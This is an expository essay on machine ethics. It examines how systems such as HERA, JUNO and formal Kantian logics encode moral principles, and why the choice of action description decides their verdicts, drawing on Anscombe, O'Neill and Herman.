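In Hooker and Kim's 2019 article, a designer gives a self-driving ambulance many narrow instructions. One is to use the siren for a non-emergency trip from X to Y between 9 and 10 am by route Z, and others cover every pair of places and every time of day. Each instruction is generalizable because it rarely applies. Together they have the same effect as "use the siren whenever it saves time", which is not generalizable. Hooker and Kim conclude that this general plan is the one to test, since the designer derived the instructions from it.

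Here an auditor can infer the designer's general plan from the number of instructions. But if the software contains only one instruction, for trips from the hospital to the airport, an auditor who sees only the code can't tell which plan to test. One designer might have written the instruction as the first of many, while another, with no general plan, would write the same code but never extend it to any other trip. If several engineers approved the instruction for different reasons, there may be no single plan behind it.

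Combining rules creates another difficulty. A designer might write one rule for medical emergencies and another for important errands. The single rule "use the siren if there is an emergency or an important errand" produces the same behaviour as the two separate rules. It is also more general than either, so maximality seems to select it. But emergencies would still happen if everyone followed this rule, so its condition could still be true. The rule therefore passes the test and permits the errands. If the rule also requires that the siren save time, it fails, because drivers would ignore sirens, and the ban then covers real emergencies as well. To avoid both results, the designer has to treat emergencies and errands as separate reasons, even though the ambulance behaves the same whether they are separate or combined.

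Machine learning makes the reasons even harder to find. Hooker and Kim regard a neural network's output as a cause of the machine's behaviour, not a reason for it. They suggest testing the plan "if this network indicates siren and lights, use them" by asking what would happen if all ambulances obeyed the network. But this plan refers to the network instead of giving a reason. If the company relies on the network because it shortens journeys, maximality requires testing that reason instead. Kim and colleagues mention deriving approximate rules from a trained system, but such rules describe when the network turns on the siren, not why anyone wants it to.

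According to Hooker and Kim, a truly autonomous machine would have to supply its own reasons and test the general plan behind them. Language models can already state a reason for each choice, but that reason may be as narrow as the ambulance driver's. Developers can check it as Hooker and Kim check his, by changing one circumstance at a time and seeing whether the choice changes. If a model uses the siren as readily for the day-care run as for the appointment with the boss, then meeting the boss was not part of its plan, even if its stated reason mentioned the boss.

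## Checking means, ends and consequences in a causal model

McDonald objected mainly that none of Hooker and Kim's principles forbids treating a person merely as a means. Martin Mose Bentzen and Felix Lindner had already written that prohibition as a formula a computer can check, in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. The formula is part of HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a Python library that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel presented in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017).

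HERA represents a situation as a network of causes and effects and lets the user choose which ethical principle to apply. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel wanted several principles in one library because an action that passes all of them may be acceptable to more people, and because a robot can hesitate and ask for advice when the principles conflict. The first version of the library contained no Kantian principle. They tried the library on a talking robot named IMMANUEL.

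### A care robot's lie

In one test case, an elderly man named Mr Smith won't exercise or eat well. His care robot tells him that it will end up in the junkyard unless it can motivate him. This is false, but he believes it and starts exercising.

A causal agency model describes the case in six parts:

- **Actions:** the robot can lie or refrain.
- **Consequences:** Mr Smith has a false belief, is motivated, exercises and is healthy.
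- **Causal equations:** `belief := lie`, `motivated := belief`, `exercises := motivated` and `healthy := exercises`.
- **Intentions:** for each action, the action itself and the results the agent is aiming at. By lying, the robot intends to lie and to make Mr Smith healthy.
- **Utilities:** −1 for the false belief, +5 for health and −5 for ill health.
- **Options:** the possible choices, with exactly one action in each.

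Everything in the model is either true or false, and the equations may not be circular. The computer can therefore work out all the consequences in order once someone picks an action. All four are true if the robot lies and false if it refrains.

HERA uses a "but-for" test of causation. X causes Y if both are true and Y would have been false if X had been false. The program checks this with an intervention, which sets X to false, ignores X's own equation and recalculates everything that depends on X. If the robot lies but the program sets the variable for Mr Smith's false belief to false, he doesn't exercise and isn't healthy, so his false belief is a cause of his health.

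An ethical principle is a formula about a causal model, and an action is permissible if the formula is true when the agent chooses that action. HERA determines whether the formula is true by model checking, so it doesn't need to search for a proof.

### Three principles, three verdicts

The utilitarian principle permits only the options with the highest total utility. Lying scores −1 + 5 = 4. Refraining scores −5, or −4 if having no false belief counts as +1. Either way, the robot is allowed to lie and is not allowed to refrain.

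The Pareto principle compares options without adding their benefits and harms together. It permits an option if no other option dominates it. One option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones and is better in at least one respect. Lying makes Mr Smith healthy but creates a false belief, and refraining does neither. Neither option dominates the other, so the robot may lie or refrain.

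The principle of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect but not as a means, has five conditions:

| Condition | Does the lie meet it? |
|---|---|
| The act itself is good or neutral. | Yes, its utility is 0. |
| The agent intends nothing bad. | Yes, the robot does not aim at the false belief. |
| The agent intends something good. | Yes, health. |
| No bad consequence causes a good one. | No, the false belief causes health. |
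| The consequences are good overall. | Yes, they add up to 4. |

The lie fails the fourth condition, so the principle forbids it. Lindner and colleagues list refraining as "not applicable" because inaction causes nothing in their models, but elsewhere in the paper they call it permissible. Under the formula itself, if the robot intends nothing beyond refraining, it intends nothing good, so refraining fails the third condition and the robot has no permissible option. A developer would need a separate rule for inaction.

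The verdicts also depend on where the modeller puts the −1. Lindner and colleagues suggest that someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself could attach it to the lie instead of the false belief. Double effect still forbids the lie, now under the first condition. But the Pareto principle depends only on consequences. If the false belief is now neutral, the lie has no bad consequences and dominates refraining, so the principle forbids the robot to be honest.

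A weakness of the but-for test is that it doesn't count an act as a cause of death if the victim would have died anyway. In another case from Lindner and colleagues, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, which would save the other three. Double effect permits this, and they explain that throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death because he would have drowned anyway. Bentzen and Lindner acknowledge the same limitation in the case of a man who is shot when he is already about to die of poison, where the test does not count the shot as a cause of his death.

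### Who is affected, who is a means and who is an end

To encode the Formula of Humanity, Kant's second formula, Bentzen and Lindner remove utilities from the model and list each action's goals instead of its intentions. They also add background conditions, a list of the persons who count morally (including the agent), and a record of whom each action or consequence affects positively or negatively.

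A person is an *end* of an action if at least one of its goals affects them positively and none affects them negatively. There are two readings of *means*:

- **Reading 1:** a person is a means if the action, or something it causes, affects them and helps cause one of the goals.
- **Reading 2:** a person is a means if the action, or anything it causes, affects them at all.

An action is permissible if everyone who is a means is also an end:

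∀p (Means(p) → End(p)).

Reading 1 is closer to the everyday idea of using someone. Reading 2 also covers side effects. On both readings, a person can be a means even if the action only benefits them.

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bob kills himself because he is in pain. | Forbidden | The act affects Bob, but its goal, his death, does not benefit him. |
| Bob amputates his leg to survive. | Permitted | The act harms Bob, but its goal benefits him. |
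| Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia. | Forbidden | Alice's happiness is only a means to Celia's. |
| Bob does the same, but also wants Alice to be happy. | Permitted | Alice is now an end as well. |
| Bob borrows $100 from Alice and intends to keep it. | Forbidden | Alice is a means, and the goal harms her. |
| A bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. | Permitted on Reading 1, forbidden on Reading 2 | The one person's death is a side effect that does not help save the five. |
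| Bob lets Alice drown. | Permitted | Refraining causes nothing, so nobody is a means. |

HERA's formula is demanding. It forbids the gift in the first flower case, though utilitarianism and double effect would both permit it because everyone benefits and nobody is harmed. To satisfy the formula, a taxi passenger has to make the driver's earnings one of her goals, and someone defending herself against a murderer has to want something good for him too, such as his staying out of jail. The formula doesn't take consent into account, so it forbids buying bread from the baker in McDonald's example unless the customer also wants him to benefit.

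Leaving out consent also makes the formula too permissive. Mr Smith's false belief affects him and helps make him healthy, so he is a means on both readings. But his health is the robot's goal and benefits him, so he is also an end. The formula therefore permits the lie, which double effect forbids. Kant would have rejected it too, because Mr Smith cannot agree to a plan that works only if he doesn't know about it.

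The false promise gets the expected verdict, but the verdict doesn't depend on the promise being false. The model contains one action, borrowing, and one consequence, that Bob keeps the money forever. It doesn't represent a promise or what Alice believes, so if Bob picked her pocket instead, only the name of the action would change.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* objects that the encoding relies on an informal and subjective notion of being affected. The suicide case supports this objection. Bob wants relief from pain, but in the model his goal is death, which is coded as affecting nobody. If the modeller adds relief from pain as a consequence, makes it the goal and counts it as good for Bob, the same formula permits the suicide. Bentzen and Lindner reason that Bob cannot benefit because he no longer exists. The modeller has to accept or reject this philosophical claim before running the program.

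Since the formula permits Bob to let Alice drown, Bentzen and Lindner add a "meritorious principle" for Kant's duty to help others. The agent should choose a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice benefits one person and refraining benefits nobody, so Bob should rescue her. This principle doesn't help with Kant's example of wasted talent. If Bob could become a great artist but prefers an easy life, either goal benefits only Bob. Bentzen and Lindner say they have no way to represent what makes laziness wrong here.

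### Why this is not a universal-law test

A HERA model describes one situation in which one agent chooses one action. The options differ in what this agent does, so none of these checks tests what would happen if everyone did the same.

A test based on the practical reading of Kant's universal-law formula would give different verdicts from HERA's formula. The first flower case passes this test because the plan would still work if everyone gave flowers to one friend to please another. The commuter who leaves at seven to get a clear road fails it, but HERA's formula permits her plan if her one car makes no difference to anybody else.

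HERA's interventions could still be used to build a universal-law test. Suppose that Anna and Carl both need money, and that lenders stop believing such promises only if both of them lie:

```
believed   := not (anna_lies and carl_lies)
anna_money := anna_lies and believed
```

If Carl is honest and Anna lies, she gets the money. To universalize her maxim, the program would set `carl_lies` to true and recalculate. Nobody would then believe her, so she would get no money and her maxim would fail.

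HERA would need several additions to do this by itself. Each person would need their own set of actions, with one choice per person. The model would have to record that Anna's lie and Carl's lie are the same kind of act and that both people are in the relevant circumstances, so that the program can identify whose behaviour to change. Someone would have to supply the equation for how lenders respond. The library would also need a principle that checks whether the goal still comes about after the intervention. At present, a modeller could enter Carl's lie as a background condition and switch it on by hand, but the program would not treat it as a person's action.

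This approach would avoid the problem with Carl the water drinker in Olson's logic, because an intervention would override his habit and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The commuter would still fail, however. Olson plans to explore causal agency models in future work.

### Extracting reasons

Early versions of HERA could report which conditions of a principle an action had violated, and IMMANUEL turned these reports into prepared sentences. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney added a method that derives the reasons for a judgment from the principle's formula.

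Their example is a trolley that will kill person 1 unless a bystander pulls a lever, in which case it will kill person 2. They apply a do-no-harm principle, which forbids an action if it causes anything bad:

Bad(c) → ¬Causes(a, c), for every consequence c of action a.

Pulling the lever violates this formula. A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict. Here those facts are that person 2's death is bad and that pulling the lever causes it. A *necessary reason* is a smallest condition without which the verdict would have been different. Each of the two facts is a necessary reason, since pulling would be permissible if the death were not bad or if pulling did not cause it.

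The principle permits refraining, and HERA finds two sufficient reasons for this. Both include the fact that refraining doesn't cause person 1's death. One adds that refraining doesn't cause person 2's survival, and the other adds that person 2's survival isn't bad. Only the shared fact is both necessary and part of a sufficient reason, so HERA can explain briefly that refraining is permissible because it doesn't cause person 1's death.

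Sometimes no such short explanation exists. If pulling the lever killed both people, either death would be enough to forbid it, so neither would be necessary. The necessary reasons would be "or" statements, for example that pulling causes the death of person 1 or of person 2. The method is also slow, taking several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer to explain a verdict under double effect, even for this small example.

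HERA can only explain a verdict using what is in the model. Lindner and Möllney also test a simple deontological principle, which permits any action that isn't bad in itself. This principle permits pulling the lever, because they gave that action a utility of 0. Many textbooks say that deontology forbids it, and Lindner and Möllney note that a modeller can get that verdict by giving the action a negative utility. HERA would then explain that pulling the lever is impermissible because it is bad, which only repeats what the modeller entered.

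*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that lets users ask why a robot's plan includes one action rather than another. If someone asks why the robot is planning a burglary instead of buying flowers, the program makes a plan that includes buying flowers and compares the ethics of the two plans. In a user study, explanations with and without a comparison both helped people understand the robot's principles, and those with a comparison worked better in some circumstances.

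### Changing the model with the context

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) raises the concern that a person has to build HERA's causal models in advance, and that the agent cannot revise them when its environment changes. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel had partly addressed this by letting a robot learn utilities. In their example, the robot doesn't know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad, so it starts with four equally likely models. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, it is 80% confident that baking a cake is permissible under the utilitarian principle, and 96% confident under the Pareto principle. The method updates only the robot's beliefs about what is good, not the causal equations.

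Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), change more of the model. Their program, JUNO, starts with a default model and a list of contexts. Each context has a *guard formula*, such as "it is night", and a set of changes that apply when the formula is true. JUNO repeats the following steps:

1. Observe the surroundings and update its beliefs.
2. Find every context whose guard formula is true.
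3. Return to the default model and make the changes for those contexts.
4. Ask HERA which actions are permissible in the resulting model.
5. Choose one of them and carry it out.

A context can change utilities and who is affected, and it can add goals and facts. In a smart home, for example, being able to see has a utility of 10 during the day and 0 at night, when being awake is bad for the residents. Contexts may overlap as long as they don't assign different values to the same thing. They cannot change the causal equations, and people still have to write them, so JUNO addresses only part of Nallur's concern.

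Dennis and colleagues tested JUNO in a simulated home where it can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. The console keeps noisy children quiet. With the utilitarian principle, JUNO turns it on whether the parent wants quiet to watch television or to wrap Christmas presents. With Kant's second formula, JUNO turns it on only when the parent wants to wrap presents. The children benefit from the wrapped presents but not from the parent watching television, so in the television case they are treated merely as a means, even at times when playing games is good for them.

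The Kantian formula can rule out actions but does not rank those that remain. On a quiet evening it permits every action, so JUNO would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore use the utilitarian principle to choose among the permitted actions.

They also found that users had trouble listing the goals of each action. JUNO instead has one list of goals for the whole system and counts a result as an action's goal if it is on the list and the action causes it. This is easier to use, but it weakens the Kantian test. If Alice's happiness is on the list, giving her flowers counts as treating her as an end even if the only reason is to please Celia.

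Users may want to change the contexts, for instance when they become more relaxed about screen time, and a change could have dangerous side effects. Dennis and colleagues therefore used a model checker to verify a safety property:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate)).

Here □ means "at all times", ◇ means "eventually", B stands for what JUNO believes and D for what it tries to do. The formula means that whenever JUNO believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. The checker went through every combination of contexts and every order in which they could change, and proved the property for both the utilitarian and the Kantian version. If a user's change broke the property, the checker would return a sequence of events in which JUNO fails to evacuate. The proof doesn't cover fires that JUNO fails to detect, and it doesn't guarantee how soon JUNO will try to evacuate.

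### From single actions to plans

HERA originally judged one action at a time. This doesn't work well for a robot that plans several steps ahead, because a step that lowers utility now may be needed for a much better result later. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore applies the principles to whole plans. A journal version followed in 2020.

Judging a plan requires a test of causation other than the but-for test. Suppose a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Removing only one of them makes no difference, so on the but-for test neither makes the object visible. The new test is whether removing some combination of steps or effects would change the result. If a robot poisoned a man and then shot him, this test would also identify the harm, because he would survive if the robot did neither. But if somebody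 else poisoned him, removing the robot's shot would not save him.

A plan with n steps has 2ⁿ combinations of steps to consider, which is more than a million for 20 steps. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel prove that checking a plan under do-no-harm or double effect is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking the utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder, because the program has to consider every state that any other plan could reach. Checking that no step is bad in itself takes one pass through the plan.

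HERA's developers maintain the library on GitHub, in Python and Prolog versions. piwheels' *ethics* page lists version 0.22.3, from October 2019, as the latest release of the Python package. In the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session*, students use the library to encode Bentzen and Lindner's suicide and false-promise cases, deciding for themselves what the goals are and whom each event affects.

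## How the description of an action decides the verdict

Users of the other systems, like HERA's users, have to describe an action before the program can check it, and the formats for doing so differ a good deal.

| System | What it takes as the action | What it has no place for |
|---|---|---|
| Kroy's formula | A person and an act | The purpose |
| Gensler's golden rule | An act with all its universal properties | Which individuals are involved |
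| *Automated Kantian Ethics* | Circumstances, an act and a goal | Side effects |
| *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* | An act and a purpose | Circumstances |
| Hooker and Kim | Reasons and an act | Anything that is not one of the agent's reasons |
| Diekmann's number world | A change from one world to another | Intentions |
| *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* | A causal model of an act, its effects, its goals and the people affected | Other people doing the same |

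If a format has no place for some feature of an action, that feature cannot affect the verdict unless someone includes it in another part of the input. A person also has to choose the words used in any of these formats.

### One deed, five descriptions

Anna asks Ben for a loan and promises to repay it, knowing she will never be able to. Suppose we keep the deed and the test fixed and change only the wording of her maxim. The test is a version of Singh's repaired one. A maxim fails the test if its purpose is not achieved in any world where its circumstances apply to Anna and everyone to whom they apply does the act. The background facts are that many people are short of money, lenders turn all of these people away if they all make false promises, Ben turns everyone away if a crowd comes to him, and Anna has no other source of money.

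| Anna's maxim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When short of money, I will make a false promise, to get the money. | Fails | Everyone in need lies, so lenders turn them all away. |
| When short of money, left-handed, born in March and the owner of two cats, I will make a false promise, to get the money. | Passes | Too few people lie for lenders to react. |
| When short of money, I will ask for a loan, to get the money. | Passes | Most borrowers may be honest, so Anna can still find a lender. |
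| When short of money, I will ask Ben for a loan, to get the money. | Fails | A crowd comes to Ben. |
| When short of money, I will talk to someone, to get the money. | Passes | Everyone in need can talk to someone without spoiling Anna's plan. |

Each maxim combines true statements about Anna's situation, her act and her purpose. The test works correctly every time, yet it forbids her act under two of these descriptions and allows it under three. Some of the descriptions also fit innocent people. For example, under the fourth maxim, the test also forbids Carl from asking Ben for a loan that Carl will repay.

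### Too narrow, beside the point, too vague

Singh gives an example of a maxim that is too narrow: "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." She says it passes although it shouldn't. But it passes only if the universal law applies just to people called John Doe, and her printed definitions don't produce that law. They include a variable for the person in the act but treat the circumstances as a complete statement, with no such variable. Universalizing the maxim therefore makes everyone lie in any world where this one agent is called John Doe. When everyone lies, nobody gets any money, so the repaired test forbids the maxim.

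Leaving the blank out of the circumstances doesn't solve the problem of tailoring, because it also makes harmless maxims fail. Suppose Anna is the only surgeon on a ship and operates to save a patient. If her maxim is universalized in the same way, all the passengers operate too, and the patient dies. The circumstances need their own blank, as in the version of the test used above, but then the John Doe maxim passes.

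A maxim can also include a circumstance that is true but irrelevant. Singh mentions critics of Kant who consider a man whose maxim is to marry a man, when he is a man himself, because he wants to spend his life with him. The critics say that if all men did this, sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians reply that his real maxim is to marry a man when he loves him, which everyone could adopt. Singh concludes that wording a maxim correctly takes social knowledge, in this case that people generally marry for love and not simply because of their partner's gender.

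On a strict practical reading, even the critics' version passes, because the two men could still spend their lives together if nobody had children. It fails only if the test also requires that the agent would still exist. Singh's argument about the mother who kills her crying child adds this requirement, since it relies on the danger that her own mother would have killed her. By the same reasoning, the agent's father would have married a man, and the agent would never have been born. But this reasoning would also forbid a monk from taking a vow of celibacy.

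Olson's example is too vague. In the proof against murdering a rival for a job, the universal law has another candidate murder the murderer. Suppose the modeller instead writes that the murderer "destroys a collection of cells", which is also true. The law then requires only that everyone who wants to be hired over a rival destroy some cells, which they can all do by peeling an orange. Nobody has to kill the murderer, so the contradiction disappears and the maxim is permissible.

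The proof fails because the background facts use particular words. One is that a murder secures the job only for someone whom nobody else murders. A prover can't apply this fact to `destroyCells` unless someone adds that her action is a murder. Olson's first proof avoids this problem because the modeller has classified false promises as promises. If the modeller writes that Anna "talks to" Ben, no fact about trust applies to her. The prover can check every inference and still not detect that the classification is missing.

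Including the right circumstance doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. In another of Singh's examples, a military drone has the maxim of bombing a weapons factory next to a hospital, when at war, to end the war soon. Most people would consider the hospital the most important fact in this maxim, but on the practical reading it doesn't change the verdict, because bombs destroy the factory whether or not a hospital is beside it, and the purpose succeeds or fails just the same.

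### The argument, premise by premise

These cases support a general argument:

1. The verdict on a deed depends on which true description of it someone tests.
2. Every deed has indefinitely many true descriptions.
3. The test does not rank them.
4. So someone must judge which description is relevant before the test can give a verdict on the deed.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives a fuller version of this problem in *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2014), the online edition of a chapter she first published in 1975. A principle combines a description of an agent with a description of an act, and a deed falls under every principle whose descriptions fit both the agent and the deed. A test of principles can therefore settle what to do only if all the principles that cover the deed pass or all of them fail. O'Neill thinks this hardly ever happens, and that the problem affects every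 theory that tests principles and claims to guide action.

Two rules would let a program use all the true descriptions of a deed without ranking them, but both give wrong verdicts. The first permits a deed if at least one description passes. It would permit almost anything, including Anna's lie, because almost any deed has a true description narrow enough to pass. The second forbids a deed if at least one description fails. It would forbid Carl's honest request, because "ask Ben for a loan" fails.

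### Anscombe's objection

The argument goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, who taught O'Neill at Oxford. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she called Kant's rule "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description" of an action. Kant's views on lying were so strict, she wrote, that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything more specific, such as a lie in certain circumstances. She made the same complaint about Mill, who assumed that a murder or a theft could be described in only one way. In her view, an action that falls under one principle of utility can usually be redescribed so that it falls under others. *Rething Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe* (2025) presents the result as one action being good under one description and evil under another.

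Anscombe also explains why nobody can settle the matter by listing the facts. Suppose a customer orders potatoes, and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill. These facts normally justify saying that the customer owes the grocer money, but they don't entail it, because the circumstances may be exceptional. For example, the grocer may have lost a bet and sent the bill as a joke. We can explain what counts as exceptional only by giving examples, and we can always imagine a further circumstance that would change the conclusion again.

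"Anna spoke certain words to Ben" does not entail "Anna made Ben a promise", because an actress who speaks the same words on stage promises nothing. A rule for inferring the promise from the words therefore has to be a default, like "birds fly", and nobody can list all its exceptions.

A customer who cheats the grocer out of his money is a "bilker", and bilking is a kind of injustice. Anscombe treats all these words as factual. On that view, "murder" can also be a factual word in Olson's proof, which derives the ban without any premise that murder is wrong. But the ban depends on the writer's choice of "murder" instead of "destroys a collection of cells".

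The problem also arises outside Kant's ethics. In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill recalls a Harvard seminar in the late 1960s in which Robert Nozick's students worked through a decision theory textbook. Decision theory's models assume that one can list all of an agent's options, and she came to think that this assumption raises the same worries about relevant descriptions.

HERA's model of the care robot illustrates her point. The robot can only lie to Mr Smith or refrain, and under the utilitarian principle it should lie because lying scores 4. Suppose the modeller adds a third option in which the robot offers to go for a walk with him, and the offer motivates him equally well. This option scores at least 5, because he becomes healthy without acquiring a false belief. The utilitarian principle now forbids the lie, though nothing about the lie has changed.

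### O'Neill: the maxim belongs to the agent

O'Neill returned to Kant despite Anscombe's objection. She replied that the test applies to the agent's own principle, not to the outward deed, so most true descriptions of the action are irrelevant to the test. She took from Anscombe the idea that the description in a principle shapes the action it guides. For example, Anna chooses her words so that Ben will believe she is going to repay him, and the fact that she was born in March plays no part in that choice.

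On this reply, the first three premises are true, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. The test still doesn't rank descriptions, but we only have to find out which one the agent is acting on. That is a question about her psychology and doesn't require judging which description is morally relevant. The John Doe liar would lie whatever his name was, so his name is not part of his maxim. Similarly, no one murders a rival in order to destroy cells, so destroying cells is not part of the murderer's maxim.

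This is the best answer to deliberate tailoring, but agents can fail to notice what matters. Olson gives the example of Oedipus, who killed a man on the road without knowing that the man was his father. His maxim couldn't have mentioned his father, and perhaps that omission shouldn't count against him. A careless borrower is harder to excuse. Suppose Anna never asks herself whether she could repay Ben. Her maxim is then to borrow when short of money, which passes the test.

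Timmons addresses this difficulty in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*. If the test assesses only how the agent sees her action, passing it shows that the action is subjectively right, meaning right from her standpoint. Showing that it is objectively right also requires a theory of which features matter, whether or not the agent has noticed them. This brings back the judgment of relevance that O'Neill's reply seemed to make unnecessary.

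### Herman: moral training comes first

Barbara Herman, a Kant scholar, accepts all four lines of the argument but denies that they are an objection to Kant. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), which O'Neill's article *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (2004) quotes at length, she argues that agents need "rules of moral salience" before they can use Kant's test. Agents learn these rules through moral training and use them to pick out the morally significant features of a situation and to word their maxims. Someone with this training sees that she would be deceiving Ben, and doesn't think of mentioning her cats in her maxim.

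Herman's account also deals with the careless borrower, because anyone properly trained would ask whether she could repay. It is a more convincing description of how people use principles than the idea that they choose freely among all the true descriptions of an action. But the quality of the verdict depends on the training. In a society with slaves, people may learn not to see the slaves' interests as significant. Their maxims won't mention those interests, so the test will never cover them.

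Herman therefore needs a standard for the rules themselves and finds it in the moral law. O'Neill disputes this reading of Kant because she thinks the passages Herman relies on are about the status of practical reason, not about judgment. Herman's view also risks circularity. If people can apply the moral law only to descriptions that the rules provide, they can't use the law to correct the rules unless they have another way of knowing what it requires.

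Timmons suggests that Kant's Formula of Humanity identifies the morally relevant features of an action. On his interpretation, this formula states what makes actions right or wrong, and therefore which features are relevant, while the Formula of Universal Law is a procedure for deliberation that takes those features as input. Moral theories often separate what makes actions right from how people should deliberate. A utilitarian could hold that total happiness makes actions right while advising people to look after their own affairs, if experience showed that this produced more happiness.

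On this proposal, the falsity of Anna's promise belongs in her maxim because deceiving Ben fails to respect him as a person who makes his own decisions. But if the Formula of Humanity already establishes that, it is unclear what the universal-law test adds. A developer also couldn't simply use HERA to select the relevant features for Olson's logic, because HERA's version of the Formula of Humanity doesn't record whether an action deceives anyone, and it permits the robot's lie to Mr Smith.

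Kant himself denied that rules alone can determine how a case should be judged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that moral laws "cannot, after all, have regard to every little circumstance". In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he argues that judgment is a talent which no set of rules can replace, because a rule for applying rules would itself require judgment to apply. Encoded rules of salience have the same limitation. A programmer can write "deception is always relevant", but something must still determine whether Anna's action is deception.

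### Five technical remedies

The developers of these systems have tried to limit the choice of descriptions by formal means.

| Remedy | A case it fixes | A case it does not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Leave circumstances out (Olson) | The John Doe liar has nowhere to put his name. | "Take a bicycle, to get home" covers both riding one's own and stealing Ben's. |
| Require well-formed maxims (Singh) | Eating breakfast, when eating breakfast, in order to eat breakfast | John Doe, whose name contains neither the lie nor the money |
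| Ban names (Gensler, Olson and Diekmann) | "Ask Ben for a loan" becomes "ask someone for a loan" and passes. | The left-handed borrower with two cats |
| State reasons as generally as possible (Hooker and Kim) | The same borrower, who would lie just as readily if she were right-handed | A thief who describes the theft as "putting something in my pocket" |
| Include all universal properties (Gensler) | "Destroys a collection of cells", because the full description includes a death | Kant's test, where the law then covers nobody but Anna |

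When a format excludes a circumstance, modellers tend to put it into the description of the act instead. To condemn the theft of Ben's bicycle in Olson's logic, a modeller can write `steal` instead of `take`, which adds the fact that the bicycle is his. This correction is sensible, but the logic's grammar accepts any symbol for an action, so someone else can dishonestly write `falsePromiseByLeftHander`.

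A ban on names may not rule out Singh's John Doe maxim, because its circumstance is the property of being called "John Doe", which any number of people can share. Suppose a developer added circumstances to Olson's logic and kept its method of replacing names with variables. The verdict would then depend on how the developer wrote the circumstance. If the developer writes `Called(x, johnDoe)`, the name is a separate term and a variable replaces it, so the law covers everyone who has a name. If the developer writes `CalledJohnDoe(x)`, there is no separate term to replace, and the maxim passes.

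Hooker and Kim's requirement of maximality, which ruled out the late ambulance driver's plan, limits the reasons in a plan but not how the act is described. The thief's reasons can be fully general: he would like an item on display, and he can get away with taking it. If everyone with these reasons "puts something in their pocket", they can use their own keys, so shops don't have to lock anything away and the thief's reasons still hold. Hooker and Kim could correctly reply that the thief intends to take the watch, but this is O'Neill's reply about the agent's own principle, and the formal definition of maximality doesn't include it.

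Using the complete description of an action prevents tailoring in the golden rule, because the imagined case shares every detail with the real one. But it is useless for Kant's test, where it tailors the law as narrowly as possible. A law for everyone exactly like Anna, in a situation exactly like hers, applies only to her, and one more false promise won't make any lender suspicious.

Even a complete description of a case doesn't make the golden rule fully independent of wording, because people's attitudes depend on how they think of the case. Anna may consent to the reversed case when she thinks of it as "a friend in trouble asks me for money" but refuse when she thinks of it as "a friend cheats me". Gensler's ideally consistent agent would recognize that both descriptions fit the same case, but a program that interviews real people would record whichever answer its question produced.

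Most of these remedies address descriptions that are too narrow. Only the complete description deals with the destruction of cells, and it ruins Kant's test. A developer might add the rule that a maxim must mention whatever makes the act succeed. This handles the murder, because destroying cells doesn't get anyone a job unless the cells belong to a rival who dies. It doesn't handle Anna's lie, because she gets the money by promising to repay it and being believed by Ben. The promise would work equally well if it were true, so under this rule the maxim mentions the promise but not that it is false, and the maxim passes.

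### Strict, flexible or learned meanings

Even if everyone agrees that "false promise" is the right description, a program still needs a way to identify one. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan argues that developers can define such terms strictly, let the machine interpret them, or have it learn them from human behaviour, and that each choice causes problems.

Strict definitions give results that few people accept. If a programmer encodes "treat humanity as an end" as a ban on starting to use physical force against anyone, the machine is not allowed to drag someone off an unsafe bridge. If the programmer encodes Kant's ethics as a ban on saying what one believes to be false, the machine must tell a murderer the truth. Adding exceptions doesn't help much, in Arvan's view, because people don't agree on a list of them, and values such as kindness and friendship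 may not fit into rules.

All the logical systems in the table of inputs use strict definitions, which cause some of their stranger verdicts. For example, the definitions of "means" in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* rule out giving Alice flowers only to please Celia. Bentzen and Lindner say they aim for a useful reconstruction of Kant rather than the correct interpretation. That is a fair defence of their scholarship, but a robot that used these definitions would still not deliver the flowers.

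If the machine is allowed to interpret the terms, it can find loopholes. Philosophers have read "respect for humanity" as requiring people's actual consent, their possible consent, or the agreement they would give from an impartial standpoint, and a machine could choose whichever reading suited its plan. Arvan compares such a machine to a psychopath who watches an enemy drown and tells himself that he hasn't killed anyone. He also discusses the film *I, Robot*, where a computer that must not allow humans to come to harm concludes that it should enslave them for their own protection. Excluding that interpretation in advance would bring back the problem of strictness, because temporarily enslaving humanity might, Arvan thinks, be justified if nothing else could prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone.

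The third option is to let the machine learn what moral terms mean from what people do. Arvan expects the machine to copy human failings such as theft and murder, and to magnify them because of its greater abilities. This is the weakest part of the trilemma. A thief can know what "theft" means, and people who break promises still use the term correctly when they complain that others have broken theirs. A machine could therefore learn what a term means from how people apply and dispute it, without learning to act as they do. It would still pick up their disagreements and evasions, such as saying "borrow" when they don't intend to give something back.

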